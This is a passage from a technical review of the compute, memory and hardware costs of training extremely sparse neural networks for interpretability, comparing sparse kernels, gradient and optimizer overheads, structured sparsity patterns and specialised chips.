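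Measured speeds are far below either figure. *Libra* reports that FlashSparse ran at 8.5 and 4.8 teraflops on two scientific matrices on an H100. RoDe, a kernel for ordinary cores, reached 5.0 and 4.1 on the same matrices. FlashSparse moved data at only 445 and 367 gigabytes per second, so neither the peak arithmetic rate nor the peak memory bandwidth limits its speed. Delays from irregular fetches more likely do. If the packing method can't shorten those delays, reducing the number of multiplications further will help little.

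### Measured crossovers

Publications report widely different densities at which sparse kernels become faster than dense ones. Much of the variation comes from which dense kernel they use as the baseline and how many tokens it processes at once.

| Kernel | Chip | Number format | Columns of $X$ | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik | V100 | 32-bit | 128 | Below 0.29 | Faster than dense |
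| Albakri | A100 | 32-bit | 32 and 64 | About 0.5 and below | 1.47 times as fast as dense on average |
| Lu and colleagues | H100 | 16-bit | 16 and 32 | About 0.5 | Faster than dense |

Sputnik's crossover density of 0.29 is much higher than the 0.01 from Gao and colleagues, but it comes from a different comparison. The V100's tensor cores don't handle 32-bit multiplication, so the dense kernel also had to use ordinary cores. Without a hardware disadvantage, a perfect sparse kernel would be faster than the dense one at any density below 1. Sputnik reached at most 27% of the chip's 32-bit peak, which is close to its crossover density. NVIDIA's own sparse library matched the dense kernel only at one-fourteenth of Sputnik's crossover density, or about 0.02.

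Sputnik can also read and write 16-bit numbers, but it converts them to 32 bits and multiplies them on ordinary cores. Its peak speed in this mode was 5.6 teraflops. A 16-bit dense kernel can use tensor cores, so Sputnik would overtake it only at a much lower density. Albakri's generated code also works with 32-bit numbers, so its advantage may likewise shrink against a dense kernel that uses tensor cores.

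Lu and colleagues compete with tensor cores, and report that no earlier sparse kernel beat the dense one on an H100 at a density of about 0.5. Their method puts as many weights as possible into a 2:4 pattern, which the hardware can multiply directly. About 18% of the nonzero weights don't fit at first, so the kernel moves most of them into empty slots elsewhere in the pattern, leaving fewer than 1% for the ordinary cores. The result depends on small batches, for which reading the weights takes most of the time.

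For densities near 1/1000, the best evidence comes from scientific computing and graphs. Shi and colleagues tested 515 such matrices. With 128 columns on an H100, FlashSparse was on average 4.4 times as fast as Sputnik and 2.2 times as fast as RoDe, but Sputnik and RoDe use slower 32-bit arithmetic. Liu and colleagues tested 414 scientific matrices with 1,024 columns. Their kernel for irregular matrices was 1.47 times as fast as the best earlier one they tested and 6.24 times as fast as NVIDIA's library.

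These comparisons are all between sparse kernels. A dense baseline would often be impractical, since one of the graphs has 10 million nodes and its full matrix would have $10^{14}$ entries. A language model's weight matrix is small enough to multiply densely, so a sparse kernel needs to beat dense multiplication on tensor cores.

By a rough estimate from the speeds in *Libra*, a dense kernel at 989 teraflops would take as long as FlashSparse at densities of about 0.009 and 0.005 on the two matrices. This agrees well with the threshold that Gao and colleagues found. At a density of 1/1000, FlashSparse would be five to nine times as fast as dense multiplication if it kept the same speed on a sparse language model.

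### Why small-batch results do not carry over to training

When a language model writes text for one user, it processes one new token at a time. For a dense layer of width 2,048, the GPU must then read 8.4 MB of weights to perform 8.4 million operations, about one per byte. The tensor cores are idle almost all the time, so reducing the memory the weights take up speeds up the multiplication.

*Flash-LLM* (2023) reads the weights in compressed form, restores the zeros once the weights are on the chip, and multiplies everything on the tensor cores. The redundant arithmetic adds little time when the cores would otherwise wait for memory. In training, arithmetic is the bottleneck for the dense kernel, so a method that keeps all the arithmetic would give little speedup.

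The next table applies the earlier intensity formulas to the same layer on an H100 at a density of 1/1000. The last column shows the largest possible speedup of a perfect sparse kernel over a perfect dense one if both read from main memory.

| Tokens at once | Dense operations per byte | Sparse operations per byte | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 340-fold |
| 32 | 31 | 1.0 | 31-fold |
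| 256 | 205 | 1.0 | 5-fold |
| 2,048 | 683 | 1.0 | 3.5-fold |
| 65,536 | 1,008 | 1.0 | 3.5-fold |

The dense kernel reads the weights once for the whole batch, so the time spent reading them per token falls as the batch grows. Beyond about 410 tokens, the kernel can keep the tensor cores busy. That is fewer than two of the 256-token sequences that Gao and colleagues train on, and training batches normally contain many sequences. The figures for the smallest batches are also optimistic, because starting a kernel takes a fixed time that is much longer than a multiplication lasting a few nanoseconds.

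Training also keeps changing the mask. Lu and colleagues prepare their storage format once, before the model is deployed, and Sputnik's reordering assumes that the pattern of nonzero weights rarely changes. Shi and colleagues found that converting a matrix took less than 1% of the running time in graph networks, where the matrix stays fixed. Top-k masking can change the mask after every update, so training would have to find the nonzero weights, rebuild the format and rebalance the rows at every step.

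## The parts of a training step that stay dense

A fast kernel for multiplying sparse weights by activations speeds up only part of training. Each step also requires computing gradients, running the optimizer update and, under top-k masking, finding the largest weights. In Gao and colleagues' method, all of these operations use full matrices.

### Three matrix products

Suppose that a layer has $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs and processes $N$ tokens at once. Let $X$ hold its inputs and $Y$ its outputs, and write $G_Y$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $Y$. A training step computes

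$$Y=WX,\qquad G_X=W^{\mathsf T}G_Y,\qquad G_W=G_Y X^{\mathsf T}.$$

The first product is the forward pass. The second gives the gradient for the layer's inputs, which the previous layer needs, and the third gives the gradient for the weights. In a dense network, each product takes $n^2N$ multiplications.

At density $d$, the first two products need only $dn^2N$ multiplications, because $W$ has only $dn^2$ nonzero entries. The third product doesn't contain $W$. It multiplies two dense matrices and fills in all $n^2$ entries of $G_W$, including those for absent connections. Even with a perfect sparse kernel, the speedup of the whole step is therefore at most

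$$\frac{3n^2N}{(1+2d)\,n^2N}=\frac{3}{1+2d},$$

which is 2.99 at a density of 1/1000 and can never exceed 3. If the sparse kernel is only 10 times as fast as the dense one, the speedup is 2.5. Annealing lowers the limit further. With an average density of 0.25 over training, the total work falls only by half.

The activation constraint in Gao and colleagues' models doesn't speed up the third product much. It acts on both sides of most weight matrices, so only about a quarter of the entries in $X$ and in $G_Y$ are nonzero. If the two patterns are independent, about one in 16 of the multiplications in the third product has two nonzero factors. The H100's ordinary cores could skip the rest, but they are about 16 times slower than its tensor cores.

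### Which absent weights should return

A training program could compute $G_W$ only where weights are active. The entry for one weight is a sum over tokens,

$$(G_W)_{ij}=\sum_{t=1}^{N}(G_Y)_{it}\,X_{jt},$$

so the cost falls to $dn^2N$ multiplications and all three products become cheap. With a fixed mask this loses nothing, because the program would discard the other entries anyway. If the mask can change, however, those entries show which absent connections would reduce the loss. Gao and colleagues point out that training uses only as many entries of $G_W$ as there are active weights, but that choosing them means finding the largest entries of the updated matrix, which seems to require computing all of them.

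Memory use is easier to reduce than computation. A kernel can compute $G_W$ one tile at a time and keep only the largest entries, so it never stores the full matrix, but it still does all the multiplications.

Random regrowth, as in SET and SMET, needs no gradients for absent connections, but it searches slowly at extreme sparsity. If each update replaces 30% of the active weights, the number of new connections tried equals the number of entries in the matrix after about 33 updates at a density of 0.1, and after about 3,300 at a density of 0.001.

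Top-KAST computes gradients only for the active weights and a limited set of candidates, which saves computation but makes the model worse. In the transformer that Jayakumar and colleagues trained on WikiText-103 at a density of 0.2, limiting gradients to 40% of the weights raised perplexity from 19.8 to 21.3, doubling the gap to the dense model, which reached 18.3. The penalty was smaller for a character-level model of Wikipedia text. At a density of 0.05, limiting gradients to 10% of the weights raised its loss from 1.14 to 1.17 bits per character, compared with 1.00 for the dense model.

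The better choice of candidates depends on density. In Jayakumar and colleagues' ImageNet tests at a density of 0.1, random candidates gave 74.8% accuracy and the next-largest weights gave 73.0%. At 0.05, random candidates gave 68.5% and the next-largest weights gave 70.4%. The researchers explain that random candidates take too long to cover the relevant weights in a very sparse network. Gao and colleagues' method can't select the next-largest weights because masking resets every absent weight to exactly zero. A program would have to store their values or rank them in some other way.

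### Dense gradients at intervals

RigL computes the full weight gradient only when it updates the mask. The table shows the largest possible saving in multiplications at a density of 1/1000, calculated with the cost formula from Evci and colleagues.

| Sparse steps between dense gradients | Largest saving over dense training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3-fold |
| 10 | 32-fold |
| 100 | 233-fold |
| 1,000 | 750-fold |
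| No dense gradients | 1,000-fold |

Evci and colleagues recommend an interval longer than $1/d$ steps, which keeps the total work roughly proportional to the density. At a density of 1/1000, that is more than 1,000 steps. Judging by the table, much shorter intervals would still remove most of the dense computation.

Computing dense gradients infrequently seems to work well enough for image classifiers. Evci and colleagues compared RigL with Sparse Networks from Scratch (SNFS), which computes dense gradients at every step and regrows the connections with the largest running averages. Both methods updated their masks every 100 steps. On ResNet-50, their accuracies differed by at most 0.3 percentage points at densities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.035. At a density of 0.1, RigL needed a quarter of the arithmetic of dense training and SNFS needed half. Using only the latest gradient in SNFS worked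 as well as averaging over about 10 steps, although averaging over about 100 was slightly better. Each batch contained 4,096 images, so a single gradient was probably less noisy than with small batches.

Very long intervals between mask updates also have a drawback. When Evci and colleagues updated the mask less often, they got better results by replacing more connections each time. For instance, SET with updates every 1,000 steps did best when it initially replaced half of its connections at each update. Such large replacements are risky in language models, where they made SMET's loss spikes worse.

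Computing the gradients of absent weights only at intervals would also require replacing Gao and colleagues' regrowth rule with another, such as RigL's fixed quota of new connections. Under their top-k masking, an absent weight whose gradient was computed once every 100 steps would have one chance to exceed the threshold in that time instead of 100.

Gao and colleagues suggest either spreading the selection over many steps, as RigL does, or approximating it. They don't specify an approximation or report testing one at this scale. One approximation would be to compute the gradients of absent weights from a random 1% of the tokens. This would reduce the work in the third product to about a hundredth, but the noise in those gradients would be about 10 times as large, and noise can add useless connections to the mask.

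### How quickly the largest entries change

Both suggestions work better if the set of important entries changes slowly, because the program can then reuse an earlier selection. For weights, the best evidence comes from Top-KAST. Jayakumar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 at a density of 0.2 and found that masks 5,000 steps apart differed less as training went on. This helps to explain why updating the mask only every 100 steps worked about as well as updating it at every step.

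In *SCAPE*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide related evidence from language models with 345 million and 500 million parameters. They ranked each layer's entries by the size of the optimizer's first moment, $m$, and compared the top 10% at adjacent steps. The overlap was high in many layers early in training. In the smaller model it gradually declined but remained substantial, and in the larger one it was noisier but stayed high on average.

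These models were dense, and the study measured the overlap of optimizer moments, not weights. Some overlap is inevitable because $m$ keeps 90% of its previous value at each step. If gradients were independent Gaussian noise of equal size, more than 60% of the top 10% of entries in $m$ would still be the same one step later. Zheng and colleagues add that the largest entries of the raw gradient can overlap much less. This is a reason to rank absent connections by their moments, but keeping those moments up to date still requires gradients for all of those connections.

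Even when most active weights carry over from one update to the next, the program must still find the few new connections. If 99% of the 4,200 active weights in a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix stay the same, it must find 42 new connections among about 4.2 million absent ones.

Communication is another dense part of training, and Zheng and colleagues designed SCAPE to reduce it. Large runs divide each batch among many GPUs, and each GPU computes its own $G_W$. The GPUs have to add these matrices together before they can find the largest entries. SCAPE instead uses the moments from the previous step to choose which entries to send, and keeps the rest in a buffer to add back later. On 64 GPUs, sending 1% of the entries cut the time per step for a 1.8-billion-parameter model from 4.80 to 1.47 seconds. In a full training run of the 500-million-parameter model, validation loss was 2.31, compared with 2.32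 when the same optimizer sent every entry.

This could reduce the communication a dense $G_W$ requires, but not the computation. The buffer of unsent values is also as large as the whole model, although SCAPE can move it to the computer's main memory.

### Memory for the Adam moments

With 32-bit numbers, masked-dense training stores 4 bytes for each weight, 4 for its gradient and 8 for its two Adam moments. If the weights and gradients became sparse but the moments stayed dense, memory would fall only by about half, from 16 bytes per matrix entry to about 8. A model with 10 million nonzero weights at a density of 1/1000 has 10 billion entries, whose moments take up 80 GB, the entire main memory of an H100.

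The moments also take time to update. For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, Adam reads the gradient and both moments and writes the moments back, which moves about 84 MB and takes at least 25 microseconds on an H100. This is negligible compared with the 1.7 milliseconds that the three dense products take for 65,536 tokens. But if sparsity made the products 1,000 times as fast, the update would take about 15 times as long as the three products combined.

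Storing optimizer moments for fewer entries made optimization worse in Gao and colleagues' tests, whichever importance measure they used to choose the entries.

The paper lists several alternatives for future work. Plain gradient descent needs no moments, and signSGD uses only the sign of each gradient. A third option keeps full moments for the important weights and uses Adafactor for the rest. Adafactor summarizes the squared gradients by row and column, which takes 4,096 numbers for a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix instead of 4.2 million. A sparse model that trains slightly worse but uses far less memory might also be better overall, because it could be larger.

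AdamS, the optimizer that SCAPE builds on, removes one of the two moments. It replaces Adam's running average of squared gradients with

$$v_t=\beta_2\,m_{t-1}^2+(1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2,$$

which it can calculate from the previous first moment and the current gradient. In Zheng and colleagues' dense runs, its validation loss was 0.03 lower than AdamW's on one model and 0.02 higher on the other. AdamS would halve the memory for moments, but its remaining moment is still dense. It might also behave differently for absent connections, since noise that averages out in $m$ still contributes to Adam's $v$ but mostly disappears from this one.

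### Finding the largest weights

Top-k selection involves little arithmetic, but Gao and colleagues found that it took up a significant share of their training time. They applied it after every update to select weights and throughout the forward pass to select activations. They used PyTorch, which finds the largest entries with a radix sort, and this is slow on a GPU.

A faster method searches for the threshold instead of sorting:

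1. Guess a threshold halfway between zero and the largest magnitude.
2. Count how many entries exceed it.
3. Raise the threshold if the count is above $k$, or lower it if the count is below $k$, halving the range each time.
4. When the count reaches $k$, set everything below the threshold to zero.

Twenty rounds narrow the range by a factor of about a million. The counting rounds only read the entries, so the method writes very little to memory. Gao and colleagues saw the largest speedups for activations, because each token's activations form a short list and the GPU can search many lists in parallel, whereas a weight matrix is one list of millions of entries.

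Approximate selection can be faster still, but some kinds of error harm optimization. Gao and colleagues tried dividing the entries into buckets and selecting the largest from each. In their code, the buckets lined up with the rows of the weight matrix, and optimization got worse. Taking a similar number of weights from every row forces neurons to have similar numbers of connections, whereas ordinary top-k masking can give more connections to more important neurons. Spreading each bucket across many rows and columns should avoid this problem.

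Other systems do the selection less often or in a different place. Jayakumar and colleagues propose doing it on the CPU, which could store all the weights and send only the needed ones to the GPU. SCAPE divides the selection among all the GPUs and uses the result one step later, so the GPUs can exchange masks while doing other computation. A one-step delay is probably harmless for weights when the mask changes slowly, but during rapid annealing the mask could be noticeably out of date.

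### Training without dense matrices

*Beyond Masked Sparsity* (Badour, van Keulen and Mocanu, 2026) presents SNACK, a layer that avoids dense weight matrices altogether. It stores each nonzero weight with its row and column number, computes the weight gradient only for active weights, and regrows connections at random. It also builds the initial mask by drawing random positions one by one, because generating a random number for every entry would briefly create a dense matrix.

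SNACK works very well for a single large layer and a small batch. The table shows training results for a 10,000 × 10,000 layer with a batch of four on an RTX 3070, a consumer GPU.

| Method | Density | Time per step (microseconds) | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dense | 1 | 497 | 4,192 |
| Masked-dense | 0.01 | 1,085 | 4,447 |
| SNACK | 0.1 | 484 | 1,173 |
| SNACK | 0.05 | 255 | 947 |
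| SNACK | 0.01 | 64 | 693 |

At a density of 0.01, SNACK was nearly 8 times as fast as the dense layer and 17 times as fast as the masked one. Masked-dense training is slower than dense training here because it does the same multiplication and also applies the mask.

The speed advantage depends on the batch being small. In a graph model with a batch of 4,096 and a density of 0.1, a training step took 160 milliseconds with SNACK's own kernel and 17 milliseconds with the dense version. Badour and colleagues therefore let users substitute other kernels and recommend Sputnik for larger batches.

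They used Sputnik to train GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model, on the RTX 3070. The table gives their results on WikiText-103. Latency is apparently measured per training step.

| Method | Density of sparse layers | Perplexity | Memory (MB) | Latency (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dense | 1 | 29.7 | 2,032 | 39.9 |
| Masked-dense | 0.1 | 77.6 | 2,261 | 41.7 |
| SNACK | 0.1 | 77.3 | 1,498 | 127.2 |
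| Masked-dense | 0.01 | 131.9 | 2,261 | 41.8 |
| SNACK | 0.01 | 130.3 | 1,366 | 70.7 |

At a density of 0.01, SNACK used 40% less memory than masked-dense training but took 1.7 times as long. Its perplexity was more than four times that of the dense model. The masked-dense version did equally badly, so the quality loss comes from the sparse training method, not from how SNACK stores the weights.

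Only the two large matrices in each feed-forward block were sparse. They contain a little under half of GPT-2's weights, so the whole model still had a density of about 0.55. Making the attention matrices and embeddings sparse too would save more memory but probably raise the perplexity further.

Lowering the density may not make these runs much faster. Reducing it from 0.05 to 0.01 removed four-fifths of the remaining weights in the sparse layers, but latency fell only from 86.1 to 70.7 milliseconds. Linear extrapolation to a density of 0.001 gives about 67 milliseconds, still well above the 41.8 milliseconds for masked-dense training. Most of the time left must therefore go to the dense layers and to fixed overhead such as launching kernels and converting between formats.

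## Regular sparsity patterns and chips built for sparsity

A GPU processes scattered weights slowly, partly because their positions are unpredictable. A training program can avoid this by allowing nonzero weights only in arrangements that the hardware handles well. In the matrices below, each row holds one neuron's incoming weights, crosses mark nonzero weights and dots mark zeros.

### Two zeros in every four weights

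$$\left[\begin{array}{cccc|cccc}
\times&\cdot&\times&\cdot&\cdot&\times&\times&\cdot\\
\cdot&\times&\cdot&\times&\times&\cdot&\cdot&\times\\
\times&\times&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\times&\times\\
\cdot&\cdot&\times&\times&\times&\cdot&\times&\cdot
\end{array}\right]$$

In a 2:4 pattern, at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Recent NVIDIA tensor cores store the other two weights with a short code for their positions and skip the two zeros, which makes multiplication at most twice as fast. The loss in quality is small if training keeps the mask from oscillating, as S-STE does.

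Gao and colleagues found that 2:4 sparsity improved throughput somewhat, especially at densities between 0.01 and 0.5, but generally by less than the theoretical factor of two. This is partly because the program has to compress the weights in two layouts, since the forward pass multiplies by $W$ and the backward pass by $W^{\mathsf T}$.

Even if the sparse products ran a full two times as fast, a whole training step could be at most 1.5 times as fast, because the weight-gradient product stays dense. *Dynamic Sparse Training with Structured Sparsity* (Lasby, Golubeva and colleagues, 2023) gives the same limit for an existing 2:4 training method, which needs at least two-thirds as much computation as dense training.

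At a density of 1/1000, the pattern hardly restricts the network. A group of four weights breaks the pattern only if three or more are nonzero, which happens in about four of every billion groups under a random mask. A 2,048 × 2,048 matrix has about a million groups, so most randomly masked matrices of that size already fit the pattern. But the tensor core still processes 500 positions for every nonzero weight.

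Sparser patterns of the same type need new hardware. In *Efficient Reconfigurable Architectures for Deep Learning*, Taka (2026) designed circuits that support one nonzero weight in every three or four, as well as 2:4. The circuits are for FPGAs, which are chips whose logic users can reconfigure. On sparse image models, Taka estimates speedups of up to 3.52 times over dense circuits for at most 13.3% more area. Each multiplier in such a design selects its input from a few neighbours, and selecting from 1,000 would take far more wiring.

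### Blocks

$$\left[\begin{array}{cc|cc|cc|cc}
\cdot&\cdot&\times&\times&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot\\
\cdot&\cdot&\times&\times&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot\\ \hline
\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\times&\times\\
\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\times&\times
\end{array}\right]$$

Block sparsity keeps or removes whole blocks of weights. Every surviving block is a small dense matrix, which tensor cores multiply at full speed.

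*BLaST* (Okanovic, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the feed-forward layers of transformers. At each mask update, it keeps the blocks whose weights have the largest sum of squares, then adds back any removed block whose gradient is among the largest, with its weights starting at zero. The density falls on the cubic schedule described earlier.

With 128 × 128 blocks and a very large matrix, their kernel was up to 16.7 times as fast as the best dense kernel at a density of 0.05. The most that skipping 95% of the arithmetic could give is a 20-fold gain, so the kernel wastes little. Training as a whole gained much less:

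| Model | Density of sparse layers | Hours, dense | Hours, sparse | Perplexity, dense | Perplexity, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.2 | 54.45 | 49.36 | 4.79 | 5.19 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.2 | 70.83 | 68.79 | 54.70 | 59.74 |

Only the feed-forward layers become sparse, except the last two, which stay dense. The program uses dense multiplication until the density falls to 0.4, and it keeps the full weights and gradients in memory throughout.

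Perplexity rose by 8% and 9% in these runs, although the paper's abstract calls the accuracy loss negligible. In a test on small photographs, one image transformer's error rate rose from 1.4% when dense to 6.9% at a density of 0.05.

Larger blocks didn't worsen results in Okanovic and colleagues' tests. At a nominal density of 0.3, the smallest GPT-2 model had a perplexity of 9.30 when the program selected single weights and between 7.44 and 7.53 when it selected blocks of 16 × 16 or larger, compared with 6.48 for the dense model. Blocks have no inherent advantage, because a program that selects single weights could choose the same weights. The likely cause of the difference is the regrowth rule, which brings back a larger and more variable share of the matrix when it works on single weights. The result points to a weakness of this rule at fine scales and doesn't establish that blocks are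 harmless.

Blocks are poorly suited to extreme sparsity. At a density of 1/1000, all the nonzero weights of a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix would fill only a quarter of one 128 × 128 block. The same weights would fill 16 blocks of size 16 × 16, which could supply inputs to at most 256 of the 2,048 neurons. For every neuron to belong to one such block at this density, the layer would need about 16,000 inputs.

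### Fixed fan-in

With fixed fan-in, every neuron has the same number of incoming weights, but they can be anywhere in its row, as in the left-hand matrix. In the right-hand matrix, pairs of neurons also share the same inputs.

$$\left[\begin{array}{cccccccc}
\cdot&\times&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\times&\cdot\\
\times&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\times&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot\\
\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\times&\cdot&\times&\cdot&\cdot\\
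\cdot&\cdot&\times&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\times
\end{array}\right]
\qquad
\left[\begin{array}{cccccccc}
\cdot&\times&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\times&\cdot\\
\cdot&\times&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\times&\cdot\\ \hline
\times&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\times&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot\\
\times&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\times&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot
\end{array}\right]$$

When every row has the same number of nonzero weights, each processor gets the same amount of work, and the matrix fits in two compact tables, one for the weights and one for their column numbers.

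Lasby and colleagues adapted RigL to this pattern as SRigL. A strict version did badly at low density because it forced every neuron to stay active, leaving many with only one or two weights. Ordinary RigL disconnected whole neurons and gave their weights to others, removing 10.9% of neurons in ResNet-50 at a density of 0.05. SRigL therefore removes any neuron with too few weights that rank among the layer's largest in magnitude or gradient. The remaining neurons share the freed connections equally.

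The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet. The dense network reached 76.7%.

| Density | RigL | Fixed fan-in, every neuron kept | SRigL, neurons can drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 74.9% | 74.8% | 75.0% |
| 0.1 | 72.8% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| 0.05 | 69.6% | 68.8% | 69.1% |
| 0.01 | 51.4% | 48.7% | 51.5% |

The difference was larger in an image transformer at a density of 0.1, where accuracy was 71.3% with every neuron kept and 76.0% when neurons could drop out. RigL reached 76.4%. Fixed fan-in therefore reduces accuracy very little beyond the loss from sparsity itself, if neurons can drop out. This is another reason to doubt the minimum of four weights per neuron that Gao and colleagues imposed.

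The speed gains are modest. When Lasby and colleagues ran a trained layer with a density of 0.1 on a GPU, it was 1.7 times as fast as the dense layer at a batch size of 256. It was 13 times as fast as the same layer in the standard sparse format, largely because that format is slow. These timings are for inference only.

Each neuron must still fetch its own scattered inputs. Ullah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *HASTE* that ordinary fixed fan-in could be slower than dense multiplication on an A100 at a density of 0.17. They instead used the right-hand pattern, in groups of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. The kernel fetches a group's inputs once and multiplies them by a small dense matrix on the tensor cores. Training never forms a dense weight gradient for the sparse layer, because the kernel computes weight gradients only for active connections and the program regrows connections at random.

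They tested this on classifiers that choose among millions of labels, such as related products in a shop, and made only the output layer sparse. The table shows results for 2.8 million labels. Accuracy here means how often the top-ranked label is correct.

| Output layer | Density | Accuracy | Training memory (GiB) | Time per epoch (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1 | 52.6% | 39.7 | 29:58 |
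| Narrow dense | 1 | 47.0% | 13.1 | 21:17 |
| Blocks | 0.08 | 27.9% | 10.1 | 23:56 |
| Separate fixed fan-in | 0.17 | 50.2% | 13.5 | 86:38 |
| Shared fixed fan-in (HASTE) | 0.08 | 52.5% | 5.67 | 21:39 |

HASTE took about as long as the narrow dense layer and was 5.5 points more accurate. Part of its accuracy comes from a separate dense layer for the most common labels. On a smaller dataset with 670,000 labels, removing that layer lowered accuracy from 48.1% to 46.8%, slightly below the 47.1% that separate fixed fan-in reached at twice the density. The block pattern did far worse here than in *BLaST*, so the accuracy it loses depends heavily on the task.

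The grouping may be hard to transfer to hidden neurons, because they acquire their meaning only during training. Ullah and colleagues grouped similar labels using embeddings that they computed before training. Grouping the labels at random instead lowered accuracy on the smaller dataset from 48.1% to 46.3%.

Shared fan-in also loses efficiency when each neuron has very few inputs. The basic 16-bit tensor-core instruction sums over 16 inputs at a time. With two inputs per neuron, seven-eighths of its multiplications would involve padding.

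### Would the networks still be interpretable?

Gao and colleagues measured only throughput in their 2:4 trial, and the evaluations of BLaST, SRigL and HASTE cover accuracy, speed and memory. None of these projects tested whether a regular pattern preserves the small circuits that unstructured sparsity produces. Testing this wouldn't require fast kernels, because masked-dense training can simulate any pattern. Researchers could match models with regular and unstructured sparsity on pretraining loss and then compare their circuit sizes.

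The patterns probably differ a lot in this respect. A 2:4 pattern alone leaves a neuron with up to 1,024 of its 2,048 inputs, far too many to trace. If top-k masking has already reduced the density to 1/1000, adding the 2:4 pattern changes almost nothing, so it should be harmless.

Blocks look much less promising. Inside a 16 × 16 block, every neuron already has a weight for all 16 channels, so spreading a concept over them requires no extra nonzero weights. The block could therefore contain the same tangled representations as a small dense network. Blocks would also force 16 neurons to read the same channels, even if their functions are unrelated.

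Fixed fan-in gives every neuron the same small number of inputs but allows those inputs to differ between neurons, which should preserve most of the benefit. However, a neuron that needs only one input still gets the full number, and the extra connections may mean little. The pattern also limits only incoming connections, so a single channel could feed thousands of neurons. Sharing inputs between neurons adds the problem that blocks have, but the problem is milder because the shared channels can come from anywhere in the layer.

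### Graphcore and Cerebras

Other chips may handle scattered weights better than GPUs, but most of the evidence comes from those chips' makers. In *PopSparse*, Li, Orr and colleagues at Graphcore (2023) describe a sparse library for the company's IPU processor. They report that sparse multiplication becomes faster than dense multiplication at a density of around 0.1, whereas earlier work on GPUs had found gains only at 0.01 or below.

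This crossover compares sparse and dense arithmetic on the IPU alone. Slower dense arithmetic raises the crossover density, so a higher crossover doesn't mean that the IPU would run a sparse model faster than a GPU. The claim also applies to a mask that stays fixed after the program is compiled, whereas top-k masking would need the library's separate mode for changing masks. The gains appear with large matrices and large blocks, the arrangement least suited to a density of 1/1000.

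Cerebras, which builds processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, claims that they speed up computation with fully unstructured sparsity. *SPDF* (2023) illustrates the potential gain on the company's CS-2 system with a graph of measured and theoretical speedup from a 2021 talk by Sean Lie of Cerebras. The graph covers one matrix multiplication, for a 12,000 × 12,000 layer of GPT-3, so it leaves out the optimizer and the search for new connections. SPDF returns to dense weights for fine-tuning, so its sparse phase can save computation but doesn't produce a sparse model to interpret. *Enabling High-Sparsity Foundational Llama Models with Efficient Pretraining and Deployment* (2024) applies sparse pretraining to Llama models and cites Cerebras's own account of its newer CS-3 system.

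### The wiring argument

Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for sparse models could not match dense hardware. Moving weights in tiles would waste bandwidth on zeros, so the chip must route each weight individually. This requires wiring that can connect any memory location to any multiplier, and that wiring takes up area a dense chip can use for more multipliers. Dense designs often use a systolic array, a grid in which each multiplier passes numbers to its neighbours through short wires. Gao and colleagues conclude that a sparse chip of the same size would always perform fewer operations per second.

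According to Taka's review of earlier accelerators, chips for unstructured sparsity need complex circuits that take up a lot of space, and the random positions of the zeros often leave the chips' multipliers idle.

The size of the penalty is less certain. During training, each weight multiplies the same channel for every token in the batch. If a processor stores that channel's values for 64 tokens side by side, one lookup can supply 64 multipliers, so the chip wouldn't need a separate any-to-any connection for each one. For a layer with 2,048 channels, storing these 16-bit values takes about 262 KB of local memory. The dense design keeps an advantage because a systolic array reuses each activation many times, whereas this processor would still read one from memory for almost every multiplication.

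More importantly, the argument limits operations per second for a given chip area, which isn't the same as the cost of reaching a given loss. Let $r$ be the sparse chip's rate of useful operations divided by the dense chip's, for equal area. Let $f$ be the number of useful operations the sparse model needs divided by the number a dense model of equal capability needs. The sparse model then takes

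$$\frac{f}{r}$$

times as long as the dense one. The wiring argument implies that $r$ is below 1, but the sparse model is still faster if $f$ is smaller than $r$.

A rough value for $f$ follows from Gao and colleagues' estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. If this figure counts multiplications by zero, then at a density of 1/1000 only a thousandth of that compute is useful, and $f$ is between 0.1 and 1 for running a finished model. A sparse chip would win at the lower end if it achieved more than a tenth of the dense chip's rate, but it could never win at the upper end. The H100's ordinary cores reach only about 0.06 of the tensor cores' peak, but that ratio reflects how NVIDIA divided the chip, so we can't infer from it what a chip designed for sparsity could achieve.

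For training, $f$ is much larger. Computing a dense weight gradient at every step leaves about a third of the original multiplications, so $f$ is between 33 and 330 even without annealing. Linear annealing over half of training raises it to between 50 and 500. No plausible wiring could make up for that, since even a sparse chip that ran as fast as a dense one would take at least 50 times as long to train the model.

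## What extreme sparsity costs in total, and attempts to avoid paying it

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, for both training and inference. They don't say how much of this rough range comes from multiplying by zeros, from poor optimization or from dead neurons. The estimate covers their whole training recipe, so some of the extra compute isn't due to weight sparsity. For example, most of their models have attention heads with only 16 channels each, which they believe makes the heads easier to interpret but uses the hardware less efficiently.

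### Equal weights or equal loss

Claims about the overhead of sparsity are easy to misread because a sparse model can be compared with three different dense ones. For example, a sparse transformer with 8 layers and 2,048 channels has about 400 million weights, of which 400,000 are nonzero at a density of 1/1000. The last column below assumes that the chip multiplies full matrices, including the zeros.

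| What the two models share | Weights in the dense model | Model with the lower loss | Compute per token, sparse relative to dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 400 million | Dense | Equal |
| Nonzero weights | 400,000 | Probably sparse | 1,000 times |
| Loss | 400,000 to 4 million | Neither | 100 to 1,000 times |

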